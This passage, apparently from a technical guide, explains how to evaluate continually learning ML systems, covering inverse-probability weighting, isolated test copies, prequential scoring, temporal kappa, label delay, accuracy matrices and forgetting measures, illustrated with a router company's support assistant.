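Data like these distort both training and testing. Manapat describes a fraud model that looks far worse when Stripe retrains it a year after launch, because the first version has blocked much of the fraud that the second needed to learn from. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, note that testing on ordinary logs underrates a new model wherever it disagrees with the old one. When Gao and colleagues updated their model on its own observed errors, it missed 71.9% of low-quality images in the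 last month of data, compared with 15.6% when they updated it on a random sample.

The company can estimate the missing outcomes by accepting a small random sample of the claims that the assistant would reject. Suppose the assistant would reject 1,000 claims this month. The company accepts each one anyway with a probability of 2% and logs that probability. Twenty routers come back, and technicians find that 10 are faulty. Each returned router represents 1/0.02 = 50 claims, so about 10 × 50 = 500 of the 1,000 claims were good.

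This is *inverse-probability weighting*. If claim *i* had probability *pᵢ* of acceptance, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a good claim and 0 for a bad one, the estimated number of good claims is

Σ *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*, summed over the accepted claims.

The same idea can score a new version that has never served a customer. Let *aᵢ* be the action that the random policy took in case *i*, *pᵢ* its probability and *rᵢ* the resulting reward, such as a click. If the new version would choose action π(*xᵢ*) in that case, its estimated average reward over *n* cases is

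(1/*n*) Σ 1[*aᵢ* = π(*xᵢ*)] *rᵢ* / *pᵢ*,

where the bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. If the random policy picks one of ten images with equal probability, it matches the new version about a tenth of the time, and each match counts ten times. The estimate is right on average as long as every action the new version might choose had some chance of being tried.

Netflix serves a small share of its traffic this way and uses the results to screen new models for choosing artwork. Three candidates beat the production system on some kinds of artwork in this test, but only the one with the largest gains produced a significant improvement in a live experiment. This suggests that the method works well for screening models but is a weak substitute for testing them on users.

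Its main drawback is high variance. In the warranty example, the variance of the estimate is Σ *yᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ* over all 1,000 claims, or 500 × 0.98/0.02 = 24,500. The standard error is therefore about 157, and a 95% range is roughly 190 to 810. Some of this variance arises because a 2% chance does not always select exactly 20 claims. Dividing by the sum of the weights (the *Hájek* form) and multiplying by the known 1,000 removes most of the variance from this source and narrows the range to about 280 to 720. Accepting 20% of the claims would narrow it to about 440 to 560, but the company would replace around 100 working routers instead of 10.

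Varying the probability can make better use of this budget. Manapat suggests letting through more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain, and very few that it scores as almost certain fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for insurers, who usually investigate only the most suspicious claims and can learn the wrong signs of fraud as a result. Insurers would instead investigate each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted risk.

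But very small probabilities create very large weights. At Stripe, a payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through counted 10,000 times, and the measured accuracy jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. One warning sign is a low effective sample size, defined as (Σ*wᵢ*)²/Σ*wᵢ²*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of case *i*. A thousand cases of weight 1 and one case of weight 1,000 together have an effective sample size of about four. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but somewhat biased.

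Companies that never randomised their selection sometimes try to estimate the selection probabilities afterwards. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a model of heart disease that learns only from patients who had a test. Weights based on the recorded inputs could not correct the selection, because testing also depended on a factor missing from those inputs. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compared estimates with the true figure and found that one set of estimated weights removed only 23% of the selection error. Companies that select at random and log the choice avoid this problem because they know the probabilities exactly.

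A support assistant can't randomise over every possible sentence, so the company must define a few actions, such as offering a refund or suggesting a repair. It should also exclude dangerous actions, even though the log will then contain no evidence about them. Where a person can judge the right action from the record alone, an audit is cheaper and safer than randomising. Pinterest has human reviewers check a random sample of the images its model has passed, and weights each verdict by one divided by the image's probability of being audited.

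Randomising individual decisions does not remove the system's longer-term influence on customers. If customers have learned over months that complaining gets them a refund, they will still expect one when their case falls in the random slice. Measuring such effects requires keeping groups of customers under different policies for a long time. Comparing learning algorithms also requires keeping each group's training data separate.

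### Testing a copy that cannot learn

A held-out question stays unseen only until somebody asks the live assistant about it, so the company tests a copy. It restores a snapshot on separate machines and stops the copy from writing to its case file and memories, but lets it read them as usual. If the copy couldn't read them, the company would be testing a different system that lacked the assistant's experience.

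Disabling weight updates is not enough. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, with memory, stored state and tools around the model. Any of these can carry a test question into the future:

- A memory store may save the question, or a summary of it, for later sessions.
- An answer cache may return an earlier reply, so that the test scores the cache or an older version.
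- A log may feed the next training run, even if the copy itself learned nothing.
- A tool may open a real support ticket, which the nightly job reads as customer data.

It is safest to block writes at the storage system, since a prompt instruction to save nothing may fail. The copy being tested needs its own empty cache, a log that no training job reads, and simulated versions of any tools that act on the outside world. Agents that have to write notes to finish a task can write them to a temporary store, and the evaluator restores the snapshot before the next test item.

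Evaluators can check the isolation by hashing each store before and after the test. If the hashes differ, something wrote to the store. They can also tell the copy about an invented router, then ask about it in a new session and, the next day, ask a fresh copy of the production version. Neither answer should contain the details they made up. Running the questions in a different order should give the same score, apart from ordinary randomness, because no question can affect the next if nothing is written to the stores.

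Testing a frozen copy can understate how well a quickly adapting system performs. Ploshkin and colleagues froze both the model and the user histories for the whole test day, although real music services update those histories within tens of seconds. They accept this as a compromise because it resembles a service with daily updates. The support assistant changes only at night, so a frozen copy accurately represents one day's service.

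### What held-out data costs

Holding out data leaves less for training, and recent data can be especially valuable. Gusak and colleagues held back the last stretch before the test to choose between models, then retrained the winner with that stretch included. On a dataset of beauty-product reviews, its ranking score rose from 0.022 to 0.040, an unusually large gain. But the retrained model is a new version, and the held-back stretch can no longer be used to test it. The router company's hash withholds less recent data, because it removes 5% of the customers from every period and lets the assistant learn from the newest conversations of the other 95%.

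Some users get worse service when their data is held out. A recommender that learns nothing from a listener can offer her only what is popular. The operator can reduce this problem by using her history for her own recommendations but not for training the shared weights. The test then measures personalisation for people who did not contribute to the shared model, which is usually what the operator wants to know. Rotating the hold-out spreads the burden, but a user who joins it late has already influenced the weights. Her later activity can show how a model treats an unseen user only if that model was rebuilt without her data.

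Letting a random slice through harms some people, such as a shopkeeper who receives a fraudulent payment that Stripe would have blocked. Manapat suggests treating this as a monthly budget for intentional losses. Google advises exempting 1% of all traffic from a spam filter if the results will also train the filter, and 0.1% or less if they will only measure its performance, since 10,000 examples are enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

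Held-out conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, and the company wants to keep them for months to compare versions. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand deletion of their data in many circumstances. When a customer does so, the company has to find their conversations in the test set and in saved snapshots, whose case files may hold copies. Each deletion changes the test, but if the company stores a separate result for every question, it can recalculate the old versions' scores on the questions that remain. It has to delete the results from that customer's conversations too.

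## Scoring each prediction before the system learns from it

The hold-out costs the router company 5% of its training data. *Test-then-train evaluation* costs none, because every item in the stream serves first as a test question and then as training data. It repeats five steps:

1. The system makes a prediction from the input alone.
2. The evaluator records the prediction, along with the time and the version that made it.
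3. The correct answer arrives.
4. The evaluator compares the answer with the recorded prediction and updates the score.
5. The system learns from the item.

The support assistant goes through this cycle once a day. Tuesday's version answers Tuesday's questions, and the company scores those answers before the nightly job trains on them. The company has to score the answers customers received on Tuesday, not new ones from Wednesday's version, because that version has already trained on those questions.

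Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging statistical forecasts this way and called the approach *prequential*, short for "predictive sequential". His tutorial *Prequential Analysis* compares it with cross-validation, which splits a fixed dataset into parts and tests on each in turn. Neither method uses an item to forecast itself, but cross-validation can use item A to predict item B and B to predict A, while the prequential approach uses only earlier items to predict later ones. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, developed the method for data streams, where both the data and the model keep changing.

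### Averaging the results

Let *cᵢ* be 1 if the prediction for item *i* was correct and 0 if it was wrong. After *n* items, the simplest score is the *running mean*, which counts every result equally:

Σ *cᵢ* / *n*, summed over all *n* items.

A *sliding window* counts only the last *w* results:

Σ *cᵢ* / *w*, summed over the last *w* items.

A *fading factor* α, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of every old result a little each time a new one arrives:

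Σ α^(*n*−*i*) *cᵢ* / Σ α^(*n*−*i*), with both sums over all *n* items.

A window requires the evaluator to store the last *w* results, while a fading factor requires only the two sums. When a new result arrives, the evaluator multiplies both sums by α, then adds the result to the first and 1 to the second.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy. Then a software update changes the router's menus, and accuracy drops to 60%. If the errors are evenly spread, the scores develop like this:

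| Questions since the change | Running mean | 200-item window | Fading factor 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 87% | 75% | 78% |
| 200 | 85% | 60% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 60% | 60% |

Two hundred questions after the change, the assistant has answered 900 + 120 = 1,020 out of 1,200 correctly, so the running mean is still 85%. The window now contains only questions from after the change. At this rate, it will take 29,000 questions after the change for the running mean to fall to 61%.

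The running mean can also be too low, because a system that is still improving made most of its mistakes early on and the running mean still includes them. Gama and colleagues proved that all three scores approach the same limit if the stream does not change and the learner approaches the best possible accuracy as it sees more data. The choice of score therefore matters most while the stream or the system is changing, which may be all the time for a deployed learner.

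A short window reacts quickly but is imprecise. Gama and colleagues calculate that a window of 1,000 items estimates accuracy to within about three percentage points, and that getting within one point takes 10,000 items. By the same formula, the margin for 200 items is seven points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60% but not from 90% to 87%. A fading factor of 0.995 has about the same chance variation as a window of 400 items.

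Gama and colleagues also tested how soon each score sets off an alarm after a sudden change. Their alarm, the Page–Hinkley test, adds up how far the error has risen above its past average and goes off when the total passes a threshold. They ran two learners on each of four artificial streams. With the running mean, the alarm never went off in seven of the eight combinations, and in the eighth it took an average of 19,698 items. With fading factors, slower fading led to later alarms. A factor of 0.997 cut the average delay in the eighth combination to 836 items, and the average delays across all eight ranged from 486 to 3,632 items.

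### High scores from repeating the last answer

Test-then-train evaluation ensures that no item is in the training data when the system is tested on it. But neighbouring items in a stream often have the same answer, and a system can score well by exploiting this.

Data stream researchers noticed the problem in a popular dataset where the task is to predict whether electricity prices will go up or down. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) describes a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last drift alarm. The alarms go off at random. With no alarms, the classifier always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. More false alarms make it more accurate, because it then relies on fewer and more recent labels. A method with an oversensitive drift detector can therefore appear to adapt well on this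 dataset.

At the highest alarm rate, that classifier simply repeats the last label. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them*, showed that such a *no-change* classifier outperformed many of the leading methods of the time on real streams whose labels tend to repeat. They proposed a measure that takes this baseline into account, now known as *temporal kappa*. If *p* is the system's accuracy and *p*₀ is the accuracy of the no-change classifier, then

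κ = (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

Temporal kappa is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that is only as accurate as repeating the last label. An accuracy of 90% gives a temporal kappa of 0.8 if repeating the last label is right 50% of the time, but only 0.33 if it is right 85% of the time. *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning* (Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues) lists a similar measure, kappa M, whose baseline always predicts the most common class.

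Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found the same weakness in two much larger streams of photographs, both in chronological order. The first contains 460,000 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, and a model has to name the landmark in each from 10,788 possibilities. The second contains 39 million pictures from Flickr, and a model has to identify which of about 700 places each was taken in. A "blind" classifier that never receives an image and only repeats the last label named 50% of the landmarks correctly, while random guessing would get 0.01%. On the Flickr stream, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time. These guesses probably succeed because people upload several photographs of the same place in a row.

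Neural networks can benefit from the same pattern. To show this, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which keeps most of a pretrained network fixed and trains only its last layer, always on the newest images. Its test-then-train accuracy on landmarks was 82%, more than 30 points above the best existing method they tried. When they tested it at the end of the stream on separate images from the whole period, it got 5% right. The test-then-train score could not show this forgetting because it covers only what the stream contains at the moment.

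Temporal kappa would not have exposed OverAdapt either. With a no-change accuracy of 50%, OverAdapt's temporal kappa on landmarks is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. A network trained on a random sample of all past images had an accuracy of 34%, so its temporal kappa is −0.32, although it got 42% right on the images from the whole period. Temporal kappa can show that a high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, but on any one stream it ranks systems in the same order as accuracy does.

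### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues address this problem by testing on later items. Ordinary test-then-train evaluation takes the model trained on items up to *t* and tests it on item *t* + 1. *Near-future accuracy* skips *S* items and tests the same model on item *t* + 1 + *S*. The final score is again the average over the stream.

They chose the shift *S* by widening the gap until the blind classifier did about as badly as random guessing, which took 256 images on the landmark stream and 16,384 on the Flickr stream. They used the smallest shift that worked because a longer one would give the data more time to drift, and the score would again measure something else.

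The calculation is simple on a recorded stream. On a live stream, the evaluator has to save a snapshot of the system, wait for the later items to arrive, and test the snapshot on them, because the live system will have learned from the items in between.

Hammoud and colleagues compared networks that trained on the newest landmark images, a random sample of all past images, or an equal mix of the two. Under ordinary test-then-train evaluation, the networks trained on the newest images scored highest and those trained on the random sample scored lowest. Under near-future accuracy, the networks trained on the random sample and the mix scored almost the same, and those trained on the newest images scored much lower.

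Hammoud and colleagues then compared five methods, all training on random samples of past images. CosineFC, a method designed to prevent forgetting, was the most accurate with ten updates per batch of landmark images. Its near-future accuracy was 38%, and it got 77% right on images from the whole period. They conclude that retaining what it has learned helps a model adapt, since earlier pictures of the Eiffel Tower should help it recognise the next one.

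That conclusion may not apply to every stream. The Eiffel Tower keeps its name, but the router company's returns period changed in May, and an assistant that keeps applying the old rule will give wrong answers. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), a system should keep what it knows when new data only extend a problem, but some forgetting is desirable when new data contradict what it has learned.

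The unshifted score is still valid for some purposes. If a network failure leads 40 customers to ask the same question within an hour, an assistant that reuses the first successful answer serves the other 39 well, and the unshifted score correctly measures that. It is misleading as evidence that the assistant has learned something it can still use next week.

### When the correct answer arrives late

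*Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer or feedback. Cossu and colleagues describe the standard form of test-then-train evaluation as assuming that each correct answer arrives before the next input. That assumption doesn't hold for the support assistant. A customer may rate a response within minutes, but the company might need a week to find out whether the router stayed fixed, and many customers never report back. Evaluators can compute the score from the cases with known outcomes, but these may be unrepresentative, as with the warranty claims.

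In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much late labels hurt a model's performance. At each step, a model received a new batch of images and predicted their labels. It then received the labels for the batch from *d* steps earlier and trained on those. The evaluators knew all the labels from the start, so they could score each prediction immediately, but the model could not learn from a label before it was due.

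On the Flickr stream, accuracy was 20.2% with no label delay, about 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. The first 10 steps of delay therefore accounted for about half of the loss. More computing time recovered only part of it. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 methods that learn from the new images before their labels arrive. With the same computing budget, none did better than ignoring the unlabelled images and training on the late labels. Their own method, which trains on stored, labelled images that resemble the newest unlabelled ones, did better, and in some settings it recovered all the accuracy lost to the delay.

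The fall from 20.2% to 11.7% reflects outdated knowledge and probably also the loss of the repetition shortcut, which had little to do with recognising places. Each step contained 128 images, so the shift of 16,384 images that Hammoud and colleagues needed on this stream equals 128 steps. But at a delay of only 10 steps, the latest available labels are already much less useful for guessing the next one.

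When an evaluator replays old data, a label can easily reach the model too early, because the log already contains it. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, give a protocol that prevents this. Their models predict whether a university student who used a course website this week will be inactive on it next week. The outcome is known seven days after the prediction. At each prediction time, the protocol works as follows:

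1. Collect all the outcomes that have become known since the last update.
2. Update the model with them in a single batch.
3. Keep the model fixed while it makes every prediction due at that time.

Without the third step, a student later in the file would get a prediction from a model trained on more data, and the score would depend on the order of the file. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl also chose their models and alert thresholds using only earlier periods. They did not run a less strict protocol for comparison, so it is unknown how much error their rules prevent.

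Their results also show why one overall average is not enough. Across 49,329 test predictions, the three models' average precision, which measures how well they rank the students most at risk, was between 0.665 and 0.679. In the week of 2 April 2018 it fell to between 0.359 and 0.412. Average precision also depends on how many students become inactive, so worse ranking may not account for the whole drop. The models showed no lasting decline over the two years, but a university relying on the alerts would have wanted to know about that week.

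A delay before the true label arrives can also give a system time to correct itself. If the assistant first suspects a faulty cable and changes its diagnosis after another message, scoring only the first answer misses the correction. Gunasekara and colleagues describe *continuous re-evaluation*, which scores the successive predictions a system makes for an item during that delay to measure how quickly it corrects a wrong answer.

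### When training takes too long

Computing time causes another delay. Many experiments pause the stream after each batch until the model has finished training, but a live service has to keep answering with the old version while the new one trains.

In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues therefore keep the stream running at a fixed speed while each method trains. A method that needs *k* times as much computation as the stream allows completes an update only every *k* steps and misses the batches in between. They tested seven methods on the Flickr stream, setting the speed so that the simplest, experience replay, could just keep up. Experience replay trains on each new batch together with a random sample of stored images.

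| Method | What it does | Relative cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | Mixes new images with stored ones | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | Treats errors on new and stored images differently | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | Also learns from an earlier model's outputs | 1.33 | 18.7% |
| RWalk | Penalises abrupt changes to important weights | 2 | 16.1% |
| MIR | Selects which stored images to replay | 2.5 | 11.9% |
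| PoLRS | Trains three copies to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
| GSS | Selects a diverse set of images to store | 6 | 9.1% |

Methods that needed more computation did worse, except that MIR and PoLRS were in the reverse order. One possible explanation is that the slower methods trained on fewer images. To check this, Ghunaim and colleagues made experience replay skip as many batches as each method they compared it with, and used the extra time for more training steps. Experience replay still did better than all of those methods.

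A company could also buy faster hardware so that a slow method can keep up with the stream. Ghunaim and colleagues simulated this by slowing the stream until each method could train on every batch. RWalk then did better than plain experience replay. But when experience replay used the same amount of computation for additional training steps, it beat every other method, including RWalk, and outscored GSS by 17 points. RWalk's apparent advantage over the simpler method had therefore come from extra computation.

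These scores are unshifted, so they may favour frequent updates partly because the newest labels are easy to repeat. Hammoud and colleagues' results reduce this concern, because simple methods still came first when they allowed only one update per batch and measured near-future accuracy. ACM, which looks up the most similar stored images instead of training a network, did best on the landmark stream.

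The router company faces the same limit between midnight and six in the morning. If a new method needs 48 hours to train on one day's conversations, it can use only every second day's data, and customers will get answers from an older version while it trains. A fair test of the method has to include those missed days.

### Choosing a window, a shift and baselines

The window should be long enough to reveal the smallest drop the company would act on. If customers rate 1,000 answers a day, a one-day window is accurate to within about three percentage points, and a ten-day window to within about one. A seven-day window keeps ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends from looking like drift. The company can also watch a short and a long window together, and Gama and colleagues suggest basing the alarm on the ratio of short-term to long-term error.

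An alarm from a drift detector is a good reason to read recent failures, but it doesn't prove that drift has occurred. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that drift detection is ill-posed because the result depends on which sample the detector uses to represent the current data. In its experiments, the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it reacted to drift.

To set the shift, the company can sort questions by the fix they need and build a baseline that suggests one day's most common fix for every question on later days. Suppose that fix works for 30% of questions the next day, 15% two days later and 8% from the third day onwards. The repetition lasts about two days, so the company should test Monday's snapshot on questions from Thursday. If correct answers already take a week to reach the training job, no extra shift is needed. The company should also report the unshifted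 score, because it measures the service customers receive.

Every published score should appear next to the scores of the repeating baseline and a baseline that always gives the most common answer. In Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl's data, predicting that every student will remain active is right 62% of the time but identifies nobody who needs help. The company also needs to compare any new learning method with a simple learner that gets the same amount of compute, such as one that trains on the new conversations and a random sample of old ones.

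## Measuring what is retained, forgotten and transferred

Test-then-train scores measure performance only on the data currently in the stream, so they did not show how much OverAdapt had forgotten. To find out what a system has retained, evaluators have to keep testing it on earlier material. They usually record the results in a table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each kind of material.

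### The accuracy matrix

Suppose the router company also trains a small neural network to sort customers' photographs of indicator lights into ten types of fault. It trains the network first on photographs of routers, then wifi extenders, then television boxes. Researchers call each of these stages a *task*. After every task, the company tests the network on held-out photographs of all three products.

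| | Routers | Extenders | TV boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 (routers) | .90 | .20 | .10 |
| After task 2 (extenders) | .70 | .88 | .15 |
| After task 3 (TV boxes) | .60 | .80 | .86 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, call this table the matrix *R*, where *R*[*i*, *j*] is the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*. They calculate three numbers from *R* for a sequence of *T* tasks.

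*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row:

Σ *R*[*T*, *j*] / *T*, summed over all *T* tasks.

For the light-sorting network it is (.60 + .80 + .86) / 3 = .753.

*Backward transfer* is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. It compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy right after training on it:

Σ (*R*[*T*, *j*] − *R*[*j*, *j*]) / (*T* − 1), summed over every task except the last.

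Accuracy fell by .30 on routers and by .08 on extenders, so backward transfer is −.19. It can also be positive, for example if training on photographs of extenders makes the network better at reading the lights on routers.

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier training on tasks that the network has not reached yet. It compares the accuracy just before training on a task with the accuracy *b*[*j*] of an untrained network:

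Σ (*R*[*j* − 1, *j*] − *b*[*j*]) / (*T* − 1), summed over every task except the first.

With ten types of fault, an untrained network has an accuracy of about .10. The network scored .20 on extenders and .15 on TV boxes just before it was trained on each, so forward transfer, the average gain over an untrained network, is (.10 + .05) / 2 = .075.

The *forgetting measure* reports the loss as a positive number and has two versions. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) subtracts the final accuracy on each earlier task from the accuracy right after training on it. The result for the light-sorting network is .19, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. The other version measures the loss from the best earlier score on each task. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), which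 studies software that outlines structures in heart ultrasound images, uses this version and counts any task that has improved as zero. If one of two earlier tasks gains ten points and the other loses ten, backward transfer is zero, but forgetting measured this way is five points.

The second version can overstate forgetting, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A system that has lost nothing can still score a few points below its earlier best.

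The term "forward transfer" also has more than one meaning. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the improvement on a task from training on that task, *R*[*j*, *j*] − *R*[*j* − 1, *j*]. The light-sorting network has a forward transfer of .695 by this formula, instead of .075. Forward transfer figures from two papers can be compared only if both papers use the same formula.

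### A system that learns nothing forgets nothing

If the company never trained the network, every entry in the matrix would be .10. Backward transfer and forgetting would both be zero, which is perfect stability, even though the network would be useless.

Another network might reach only .60 on routers, .80 on extenders and .86 on TV boxes, and then keep those scores. Its last row would be the same as in the table, so its average accuracy would also be .753, but its backward transfer would be zero instead of −.19. It would look better on these measures even though it was much worse at routers when customers asked only about routers. To notice this, the company would need to see the diagonal of the matrix, which holds each score measured right after training.

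Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments include a system that cannot forget. They made 20 tasks by rotating handwritten digits, with a different angle for each task, and gave every method 1,000 examples per task. The table shows average accuracy, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Method | One pass over each task | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in sequence | .53 (−.08) | .43 (−.40) |
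| A separate small network for each task | .56 (.00) | .67 (.00) |
| GEM | .86 (+.05) | .89 (−.02) |
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | .83 | .89 |

GEM, the method the paper introduces, stores some examples from old tasks and adjusts any weight change that would increase the error on them. The separate networks forget nothing because no later task changes their weights, but they do much worse than GEM because each has a twentieth of the hidden units and learns from only one task. The single network gets worse with more training because extra passes over each new task erase more of what it learned from the old ones.

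A model can score poorly on old material and still retain the knowledge. Kim and colleagues trained language models on sequences of classification tasks, such as recognising what a bank customer wants. The output layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, tends to become biased towards recently learned classes. When the researchers froze the rest of the network and retrained only that layer, most of the lost accuracy came back. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together for methods that replay old data or imitate the earlier model, and about three quarters of the gap for plain sequential training.

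Customers get wrong answers in either case, so the ordinary score is still the right one for judging the service. The retrained layer helps in choosing a repair, since fixing one layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. Forgetting can also occur without any change to the weights. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates similar stability and plasticity scores for language models that learn only by rewriting their prompts.

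All-or-nothing scores can make forgetting look more sudden than it is. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a robot that makes a sandwich in four steps. Right after training, it completed all four. After learning one more task, it left out the steak but still placed the bread correctly. After three more tasks it dropped the bread beside the plate, and after four it completed no steps. A matrix that counted only complete sandwiches would show a single drop to zero after the first new task and none of the later losses. Scoring each step separately would show all of them.

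### What happens between two tests

The matrix normally gets a new row when a task ends, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that evaluators can test as often as they like. With a row for every training step, each column becomes a learning curve. De Lange and colleagues did this and found large drops in performance that testing only at the end of each task had missed.

In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images as a sequence of 20 tasks with five classes each. It used experience replay, with stored images from earlier tasks, and was tested on up to 1,000 images per task after every update to its weights. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was 32.9%. Each earlier task also had a lowest accuracy, measured at any time after the network had learned it. These lows averaged 0.5%, so at some point the network had lost almost everything it had learned about a typical task.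 Accuracy on a typical task also fell by 57 percentage points at some stage within ten consecutive tests.

Accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when training on a new task begins, then partly recovers. De Lange and colleagues call this the *stability gap*. Testing only at the end of each task did not reveal the drop because the recovery had already happened.

In their explanation, the network already fits its stored examples well at the end of a task, so those examples produce almost no pressure to change the weights. When a new task arrives, the new examples dominate the first updates and push the weights away from the old solution. The stored examples begin to pull the weights back only after the errors on them grow. Replay therefore seems to work partly by relearning old material after damaging it. The four other methods they tested had the same problem, including GEM, which is designed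 to block updates that harm old tasks.

The size of the gap depends on how abruptly the material changes. In another experiment, the network learned three tasks of rotated digits. The lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 94.3% when successive tasks differed by 10 degrees and 69.2% when they differed by 80 degrees. Final average accuracy, the usual score, was only 6.6 points lower with the larger rotation, so it reflected little of the 25-point difference between those low points.

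These experiments used small image classifiers and artificial, abrupt changes of task. The drops may be much smaller for a service whose questions change slowly, but the launch of a new router is closer to the abrupt changes in the experiments.

Whether users notice a drop in performance depends on how the service updates. The support assistant's customers use the previous day's version until six in the morning, so they don't use the model while it is training. But if the nightly job runs out of time soon after starting on a batch of unfamiliar questions, the company could release a version whose performance on old questions is near its lowest. It can guard against this by testing the assistant on old questions at several points during the job and again before release. If a system updates the same weights it serves from, everyone who uses it during a drop gets the damaged version. De Lange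 and colleagues add that an attacker who controls part of the stream could deliberately cause such drops by forcing sudden changes in the data.

An agent can also begin to forget a task long after it has moved on to another. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each, and tested them on all four throughout. One type of agent, SAC, could still do its first task, perpendicular parking, after it had finished the second. It began to forget after step one million, probably because its store of past experience was full by then and new data started to replace the old. An evaluator who stopped after two tasks would have concluded that SAC does not forget.

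The support assistant could fail in the same way. If its nightly job replays the last 60 days of conversations, it will stop replaying April's questions in June, and any forgetting would show up only after that. The company therefore has to keep testing on April's questions well into the summer.

### Where the tasks come from

Researchers often make a sequence of tasks by splitting or altering an existing dataset. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. These benchmarks take little compute to run, and their clear task boundaries make the matrix easy to fill in.

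The design of a test can largely determine its result. In some tests the system receives the task number with each image, so it only has to decide, for example, whether a digit is a 4 or a 5. In others it has to choose among all the digits it has seen so far. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania) notes that methods normally forget very little in the first kind of test, because the system never has to tell classes from different tasks apart. Few deployed systems are given the task number. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defects in industrial parts, found that performance depends on the structure of the task stream as well as on the design of the detector, so testing with only one task order is not enough.

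Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, object that artificial splits make the data change too abruptly. Most things in the real world change gradually, and what a system learned from last year's data helps it with this year's. Earlier learning is of little use when a new task is made by randomly scrambling the pixels.

Abrupt changes are sometimes realistic, though. A factory line can switch from one product to another overnight, and the Bosch maintenance data in Feuerriegel's study covered 25 product configurations. A full matrix for them has 625 entries, 300 of which are scores on configurations the model learned earlier. A plain average would give the same weight to Bosch's best-seller and a configuration it hardly makes any more. A factory would do better to weight each column by current production or by what an error costs.

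Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a team that includes Feuerriegel, tested a method called ReCL on data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch. Instead of replaying stored data, ReCL reconstructs approximate training examples from the model's own weights:

1. It starts with random inputs.
2. It adjusts them until a weighted sum of the network's gradients on those inputs comes close to the current weights. An input's gradient describes how the network's output would change if the weights changed.
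3. It trains on the reconstructed examples together with the new data.

Engineers can add ReCL to other continual-learning methods, and it improved performance in all of the team's experiments, at Bosch and on public datasets. In an earlier version of the study, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) measured the improvement with average accuracy and backward transfer. Both measures need real test data from old tasks, so a factory that cannot keep its old training data still has to keep at least a small test set for every configuration to measure what the model has forgotten.

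### Dated data, and decay into the future

Other benchmarks use data with real dates and replace tasks with time periods. For CLEAR, Lin and colleagues sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs uploaded from 2004 to 2014 by date and divided them into 11 periods. They labelled photographs from ten of these periods in the same 11 categories, including computers, cameras and dresses, whose appearance changed over the decade. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) still uses a version of CLEAR with 100 categories and one task per year.

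When the data is divided by date, matrix entries below the diagonal are scores on past data, those on the diagonal are scores on present data, and those above it show how performance decays on future data. A deployed system always answers questions that arrive after its training, so the entries above the diagonal measure the performance its users experience. Lin and colleagues found that the common practice of training and testing on the same period makes systems look better than they are. They recommend testing on each new period before training on it, a yearly form of test-then-train evaluation.

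CLEAR, like other fixed collections, is limited because the learner does not influence the data it will see later, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out. CLEAR can measure forgetting and adaptation, but it contains no feedback loops.

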